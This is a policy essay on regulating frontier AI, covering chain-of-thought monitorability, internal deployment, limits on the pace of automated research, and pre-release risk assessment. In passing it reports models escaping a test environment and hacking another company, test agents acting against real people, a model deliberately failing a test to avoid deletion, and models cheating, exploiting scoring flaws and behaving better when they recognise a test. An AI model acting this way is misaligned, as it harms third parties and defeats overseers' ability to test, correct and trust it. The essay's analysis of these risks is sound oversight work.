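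Anthropic has accidentally trained on written reasoning in models that it later released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and an earlier, separate error exposed a much smaller share of one model's reasoning. Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself, and its case for the model's safety did not rely much on written reasoning.

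#### How an inspector could check

An inspector could look at exactly what the scoring system received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.02%. If only 0.01% were faulty, the same check would find one about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. It guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken one person about two weeks to set up, a trivial amount of work for a company of this size.

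Indirect pressure is harder to police. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give inoffensive answers can make its reasoning inoffensive too. Rewarding brevity can remove reasoning steps that a monitor needs. Redwood Research suspects that this spillover has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did. A ban on showing the reasoning to the scoring system would prevent the accidents but not the spillover.

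#### Training models to reason more openly

A complete ban could also block useful research. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its answer, without any monitor judging whether the reasoning looks good. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt is scored roughly as follows:

score = log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after all the attempts' reasoning)

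Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one attempt's answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the score is log(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning were filler, the answer would be equally likely after all four, and the score would be zero. A further penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that it doesn't develop a private code.

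The researchers tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat and hide it. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterward, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In another experiment, they trained a larger model to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less informative. Their method recovered 56% of that loss on one set of science questions but only 24% on a set of mathematics problems.

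These results show that some of the damage can be repaired and that not all training on reasoning is harmful. But penalizing reasoning is still not safe, because even after the repair the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating. The best rule would forbid developers from scoring reasoning on whether it mentions or appears to contain misconduct. It would allow other methods if the developer showed, on tests not used in training, that monitors still caught at least as much misconduct as before.

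### Whether any law mandates a technique

None of the frontier laws in force in California, the EU or South Korea requires a specific training technique. California's SB 53 lets each developer choose the methods in its framework. The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk and maintain "adequate" cybersecurity, but does not require any particular method.

The EU Code of Practice comes closer. It says that safety measures must be appropriate and must hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning, and then lists examples:

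- filtering training data, including data that might lead to unfaithful written reasoning
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- giving users access in stages
- offering safety tools to other companies
- newer methods, such as making written reasoning more transparent

A company that signs the Code can choose other measures if they work equally well. It could even penalise its model's reasoning if it could show that it was keeping systemic risk acceptable.

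China has the most prescriptive guidance. Under a technical standard that supports its pre-release filing, developers should not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. But the standard mainly covers political and social content, with little on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Whether to fix techniques in law now

The main argument against prescribing training techniques is that the methods are immature. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues gave an example of a specific rule, a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a legislature had enacted it, companies would now have to use a method that may contribute little to the safety of at least one leading family of models, according to evidence from Google DeepMind. Researchers are still working out how to measure which training pressures produce which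 traits, as Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) shows. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are similarly cautious about models' written reasoning. They want developers to measure how informative it is and take that into account, but warn that a firm commitment to preserve it could rule out better safety methods.

This argument is convincing for techniques that a law would require, but weaker for a narrow prohibition. A company required to use one filter may stop looking for a better one, but a ban on penalizing incriminating reasoning leaves it free to try almost anything else. The ban also takes little effort to follow and is fairly easy to check. Delay could be harmful because developers sometimes use an older model's reasoning to start training a new one, which may then also tend to conceal things. Voluntary restraint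 is unreliable too, since penalizing such reasoning can make a model look better behaved just before a release.

The evidence for such a prohibition comes from a few experiments and accidents, so a legislature should either let a regulator impose and amend it or set a date on which it expires. The legislature would also have to watch for companies switching to models that do much of their reasoning in numbers that people cannot read. Some researchers are developing such models, and a rule that burdened only written reasoning would give companies one more reason to use them.

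## Rules for internal use and automated AI research

Once a model is useful, its developer can use it internally without releasing it, and serious accidents can still happen. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about who may receive a model would not have prevented this, because the harm came from an internal test.

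### What a release rule misses

The internal use that causes the most concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces later systems. Developers have models write training code, run experiments, generate training data and evaluate other models. This work gives a model access that no customer has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data. Tests before the successor's release would be too late to prevent the damage and might not detect it.

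Companies rarely publish when internal use begins, so outsiders don't know how long models are usually used internally before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Internal use can start before a model is finished. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development.

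Strict rules that apply only to release could make the problem worse. A company that expects a long review could keep its best model to itself, use it to build the next one, and sell only weaker models. The public and the government would then know less about the most capable systems than they do now.

### What existing law asks

New York's RAISE Act will require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, much like those SB 53 already requires in California. But Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal use a company should disclose. A company that made only a superficial assessment could apparently comply by sending a short summary of it.

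SB 53 also does not define "extensively," although developers are expected to review a model's risks before using it extensively inside the company. Daily use by 200 engineers is surely extensive, but it is less clear whether use by five researchers running 10,000 copies is too.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, according to the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. On a plain reading, this exempts a model that a company uses only for its own research. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also excludes purely internal processes unless they are essential for providing a product or service to others. A company that uses one model to build the next could argue that this work is internal, but a regulator could reply that it is essential to the company's next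 product.

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must describe in their model reports how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This gives the AI Office some information about internal use, although it may not arrive until the model is about to reach the market. OpenAI also reported the July incident to the AI Office, so European regulators have received some information despite the exemption.

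### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to fill in what these laws leave open. Their proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. It includes models that are also available to the public, since a released model can still do sensitive work inside the company. They propose four categories of disclosure:

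| Category | Examples of what a company would report | Main risk of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing they use | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals how the company works |
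| Mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; whether staff have tried to defeat them | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, get around safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behavior | Embarrasses the company, which may then look less hard for problems |

Companies would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. This schedule makes more sense than tying reports to releases, because a company may change how it uses its models several times between releases.

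The share of training changes that a human expert reviews is probably the most useful single disclosure about automated AI research. A company can calculate it from its own records, and it should fall as the company hands more of the work to AI. Charnock and colleagues include it among the four disclosures they would prioritise. The other three are how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and what behavior the company watches for and how it plans to respond.

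Reports are hard to verify without access to the company. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An accurate written description of the same systems might not have revealed them. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a record that others can later use against them. This record offers some protection against lying, but not against a company's honest mistakes about how well its safeguards work.

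Internal use also strengthens the case for regulating whole companies instead of individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to activities such as handling secret algorithms and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems, which are unrelated to the properties of any one model.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

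METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, a seven-month gap like GPT-4's would contain about thirteen months of progress at the earlier rate.

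The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The tests also measure tasks with clear right answers. Progress on these may not carry over to messier work, such as choosing which research idea to pursue.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

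Much of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Even publishing all the evidence might not have settled whether the conclusions are correct, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

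Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

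In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said that it had not relied on what it had observed from current ones. A threshold based on expectations allows protections to begin before the danger arrives. But it is hard for a regulator to rely on, because the company makes the forecast and can avoid the threshold by predicting slower progress.

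Simpler measures of acceleration can be misleading. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, but people are poor at judging their own speed-up. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave this as one reason why the company's staff survey was weak evidence, along with its small sample and the framing of its questions. Counting code can overstate the speed-up because coding is only part of research. If it takes up half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the speed of research, even if the amount of code grows tenfold. Estimating research speed from the amount of code requires assumptions on which experts differ. METR's Thomas Kwa, who has analysed the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers, notes that some colleagues disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

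The evidence is good enough to justify rule-makers collecting much better data. It supports a precise numerical limit less well, because METR had unusually good access to one company and still would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

### What the bills in Congress would do

In summer 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* lists its provisions. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would:

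- track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves
- request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviewed
- test this ability directly when it evaluates a model before release

The bill would not limit what any company does. It also seems to rely on voluntary testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company could avoid the requests by not signing one. Even so, the figures on unreviewed work would be valuable, especially if CAISI could compare several companies and see evidence redacted from their public reports.

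The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Its sponsors released the text of their discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Besides its powers over release, it would have government evaluators test models before internal use, and it would let CAISI require companies to:

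- set and stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development
- maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight"

Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would give CAISI these powers but not require it to use them, so the outcome would depend largely on who ran the agency.

#### Tests before internal use

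In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". It is hard to decide when internal use begins, because developers constantly produce new versions and have to run a model to test it. A workable rule might be that internal use begins when a version first does one of Charnock and colleagues' privileged tasks outside an isolated test environment.

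The length of the test matters too. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before giving staff wide access to the model. A three-week government test would probably find more, but if it applied to every updated version, researchers might spend most of the year waiting. One compromise would be to require a full test for each large jump in capability and a short one for smaller updates.

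#### Human oversight

A requirement for human oversight means little unless the rule specifies what the humans must do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 changes a day and 20 engineers have to approve them. Each engineer would have less than a minute per change in an eight-hour day, but the company could still truthfully report that humans approved every change.

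An inspector could test such a system by planting faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only 5 out of 100, their approval offers little protection. A rule could set a minimum detection rate for changes that affect safety, such as edits to monitoring software or to the scoring system used in training, and allow less review for routine changes.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over the work. The paper recommends tools that detect internal agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. An inspector can check these tools fairly easily by asking a test agent to start such a run and seeing whether an alarm goes off.

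### Measuring and enforcing a rate of growth

A limit on growth in capabilities requires a way to measure them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using an index such as Epoch's, ideally with some private tests so that companies cannot train for them. The regulator, or an outside group with access to internal models, would run the tests.

Suppose the limit is one point a month on such an index. A company's best internal model scores 150 in January, and in July a new one scores 158. The maximum allowed in July is 156, so the company would have to wait until September to use the new model.

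METR's figures show how hard it would be to enforce this limit fairly. If the law had allowed Anthropic to improve its models at up to 1.5 times the earlier pace, the company would have exceeded the limit by METR's main estimate of 1.9, but not by the estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. A regulator would have to fix the tests, the starting point and the calculation in advance, and then keep using them as models changed.

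Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once most models answer nearly every question correctly, scores can no longer show much further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company might also test its model half-heartedly, or the model might deliberately perform badly. An index is therefore better for deciding when to inspect a company closely than for proving that it broke the law.

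Limits on inputs are easier to check. An inspector can compare a company's stock of chips with its computing logs, and can count its researchers. But METR's finding about compute suggests that most of Anthropic's acceleration would probably have happened even if a rule had held the growth of training compute to its earlier rate. A tighter limit would slow research, since experiments need chips, but it would also hold back harmless work. A limit only on the computing used for automated research would be more targeted, but it could be harder to check, because the same chips may serve customers one hour and run experiments the next.

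Under the AI Futures Project's preferred limit, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. For example, a model that finished training in January could not start research work until October. If building a successor then took three months, at least a year would pass between the completion of a model and that of the successor it helped build, instead of three months. The company could still train other models in the meantime with help from older ones.

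This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector would need to know only when each model finished training and which models the company had used for research, and both should be in the company's logs. The delay would also give people time to find problems in a model before it could sabotage research or shape its successor. However, the rule would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming and state whether further training restarts the delay. If it does, companies would have a reason not to fix a flawed model. The rule could also keep safety researchers from using the best models, unless the law made an exception for them that other researchers could not exploit.

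None of these limits measures risk directly. A company could progress quickly but carefully, while a slower rival let its agents change training code unsupervised. This is a good reason to require oversight and monitoring first and reserve speed limits for cases where those protections fail.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the objections to it

Some of the strongest support for such powers comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,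 called on the industry to slow down.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identifies three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good way to address them. Someone could accept the first two and still doubt the third. The institute calls the word "pacing" vague and warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases.

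The proposal would make pacing conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as building applications of existing models. This avoids a general slowdown but makes the measurement problem more important, because the government would not act until someone could show that a company had crossed a threshold.

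A second difficulty is that companies have good reasons to hide research methods that would help rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that even reporting how much computing a company devotes to internal research could prompt competitors to match it. Confidential reporting to a regulator solves part of this problem. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, which suggests that outside scrutiny is practical. But with confidential reporting, the public would have to trust the regulator's verdict without seeing the evidence, and the regulator's files would become a target for foreign spies.

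Foreign competition is probably the hardest objection to answer. If the United States slowed its companies by nine months and China did not slow its own, American developers could lose much or all of their lead. The signatories reply that the effort should be international. The Institute for Progress recommends using talks between the US and China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Verification would be difficult because a change in who writes the code leaves little trace outside the company, whereas a training run needs a large data centre.

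Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could impose limits on American companies alone, without waiting for such an agreement. The objection is strongest against long limits on growth and much weaker against disclosure, human review and monitoring of internal agents. Those measures would slow companies somewhat, but they would also make it harder for a rival's spies, or a company's own model, to tamper with the company's research unnoticed.

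## Specifying the risk assessment before release

Most frontier AI laws require developers to assess a model's risks before release, but few specify how. The most detailed procedure is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs it must identify a model's risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and start again. According to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do this, so they could set demanding requirements.

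### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company first describes how harm could occur. For example, a criminal group with little technical skill might use the model to break into a regional water company, move from the office computers to the machines that control water treatment, and shut them down. This scenario shows which abilities matter and where something could stop the attack. If the company overlooks a scenario, it will probably never test for it. The Code requires scenarios for each risk, informed by evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents.

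The company then sets a threshold. It builds 50 simulated networks like those of water companies and decides that a model able to break into 20 of them needs stronger protections. The Code calls such thresholds risk tiers. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that a company doesn't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company should choose the number before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick one above the model's score. Qiao and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

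In the tests that follow, the model breaks into 9 networks when given a simple prompt and one attempt at each. The company's testers then give standard hacking tools and ten attempts per network to a version without refusal training, which breaks into 17. Drawing out a model's full abilities in this way is called elicitation. The higher score is the relevant one because criminals won't give up after one attempt. The Code requires testers to put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model, and to give it the tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

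The score of 17 is below the threshold of 20, but 50 networks is a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, a range that includes the 40% threshold. Users may also find better tools after release. The Code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements and protections that stop working, but it does not specify the size of the margin. If the company decided beforehand to act at a score of 15, it must now treat the model as having reached the tier.

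The company adds a filter that blocks hacking requests and a system that bans suspicious accounts. It has to test these protections too, and the more its release decision depends on them, the more thorough the tests must be. It asks 20 specialists to spend two weeks trying to get past the protections, and one succeeds.

The developer can now estimate the remaining risk. If 100 criminal groups a year try this attack, 5% of them get past the protections and 30% of those succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.5 a year (100 × 0.05 × 0.3). If the first two figures are each three times too low, the expected number rises to 13.5. The developer cannot learn from testing the model how many groups will try, and some of them might have succeeded without it. The Code accepts estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Words avoid false precision, but they make it harder for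 a reader to see which assumption matters most.

Finally, the company decides whether to go ahead, which the Code allows only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. In this case it might offer the model's hacking abilities only to vetted security firms. The company has to justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But it can deliver this report on the day of release, and sometimes it can deliver only an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

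### How much judgment the steps leave

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

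Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. For cyberattacks, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

These decisions may well be right, but a regulator would find them hard to check. Nobody can count how often a model replaces a rare expert the way one can count break-ins in the water company example. The more closely a threshold describes the real danger, the harder it usually is to measure. A regulator can partly get around this by requiring the company to describe the danger behind each threshold and state which test results it will treat as a sign that the model has reached that threshold.

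### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument for why test results justify a release, which a list of the results alone doesn't provide. It begins with the claim that a model is acceptably safe in a particular setting, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The Code calls for a similar, detailed justification but does not prescribe this structure.

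Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised in much this way. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, makes eight claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

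Four moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but to much less if a single hidden problem could undermine several of them. Models behaving well only when they recognise a test would be such a problem, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The sixth claim is that Anthropic's protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if there were pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, so much of the argument depends on the third claim.

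The main benefit of a safety case is that it lays out the argument in steps, so a reader can find weak points like this one quickly. The format also makes it easier to revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests increased its uncertainty.

A company can write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous model, since it chooses the claims and the evidence. Long arguments can also sound stronger than they are. If a conclusion needs three independent claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only about 73% likely. A rule that requires safety cases should therefore also require someone, preferably outside the company, to try to refute them.

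### What a clean test result can support

Even a perfect score leaves room for a surprising number of failures. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time. So if testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials without a failure, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

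| Trials with no failures | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Failures that rate allows in a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Below about 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | Below about 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, but the tests cannot show that it is. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to 1.6%.

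The practical meaning of the last column depends on what the testers tried. If the trials were ordinary tasks and a failure means the model sabotaged one of them, 1,000 failures a day is alarming. If the trials were requests for help with a weapon, the rate applies only to such requests. If ten of the million daily uses are requests of this kind, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow about four failures a year. However, people who want a dangerous answer can keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a filter that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the method.

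The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The Code mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show that a test is sound, but it sets no minimum for either.

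Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If this is wrong, more trials don't help. For example, a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test would pass three million trials as easily as 300.

### Whether tests predict harm

The best experiment so far on biological risk suggests that tests can also overstate a danger. Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models also help beginners in a real laboratory.

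The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

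The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but even this was not statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

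The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

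The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not carry over. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

These results are weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using them as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. About a year after the trial ended, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. No published trial of the same kind has tested that judgment. Hong and colleagues' tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results do not show how many people could carry out a whole project.

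A trial like this takes too long to repeat for every release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, while the Code suggests four for most tests. But a regulator could require one every year or two to check whether the quick tests that companies rely on still predict what people can do.

### Weak effort, saturated tests and too little time

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The clearest sign is a score that rises sharply when someone else provides better tools, more attempts or more computing power. Another is failures that turn out to be refusals or software errors. The Code requires companies to look for these errors and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model had refused three of the five sampled tasks, an official would know that the score was a poor measure of its capability.

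Strong elicitation can itself be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute let its test agents use the internet so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and some of them took sustained action against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. A rule that requires strong elicitation should also require similar precautions, although a more isolated test is less realistic and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

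Saturated tests, which are too easy to measure further progress, are already a problem. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information from Anthropic and the trend in earlier models. Its review of Mythos 5.2, published in November, drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher as well as tests (METR, 2026). As tests saturate, assessments depend more on judgment and on what the company chooses to share.

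Saturation also weakens one of the Code's shortcuts. A company can skip parts of the procedure if a new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed, which the company shows partly by comparing the models' scores on quick tests. If both models score 98%, the company has almost no evidence from the comparison about whether the new one is more capable. The company must also have no other reason to think that the new model is riskier, but that condition depends on what the company knows.

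Short assessments miss behavior that appears only in long tasks. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. That would have been much better than 24 hours, but even a month of testing covers far fewer situations than a day of public use.

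### Models that recognise tests

The hardest problem is that many models can now tell when someone is testing them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this has made reliable testing before release harder and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most in tests of what it will do, which the AI Security Institute considers much harder than tests of what it can do. A model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can, even if it knew about the test, but a model that declines an opportunity to cheat may have done so only because it suspected a trap. Recognizing a test can also affect the results of capability tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out every correct answer and then deliberately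 submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This does not mean that it behaved differently in those cases. But at that rate, a cautious regulator who counted only the tests that aroused no suspicion would keep just 12 out of 300 clean results, enough to support only a failure rate below about 22%.

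Other evidence suggests that models do sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a programming task that did not look like a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring. A company that tested the model only with obvious traps would have thought it far more honest than it was.

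Anthropic's investigators also examine a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for earlier models. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic published little on how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that information a reader knows that the test results are unreliable but not whether the error is large.

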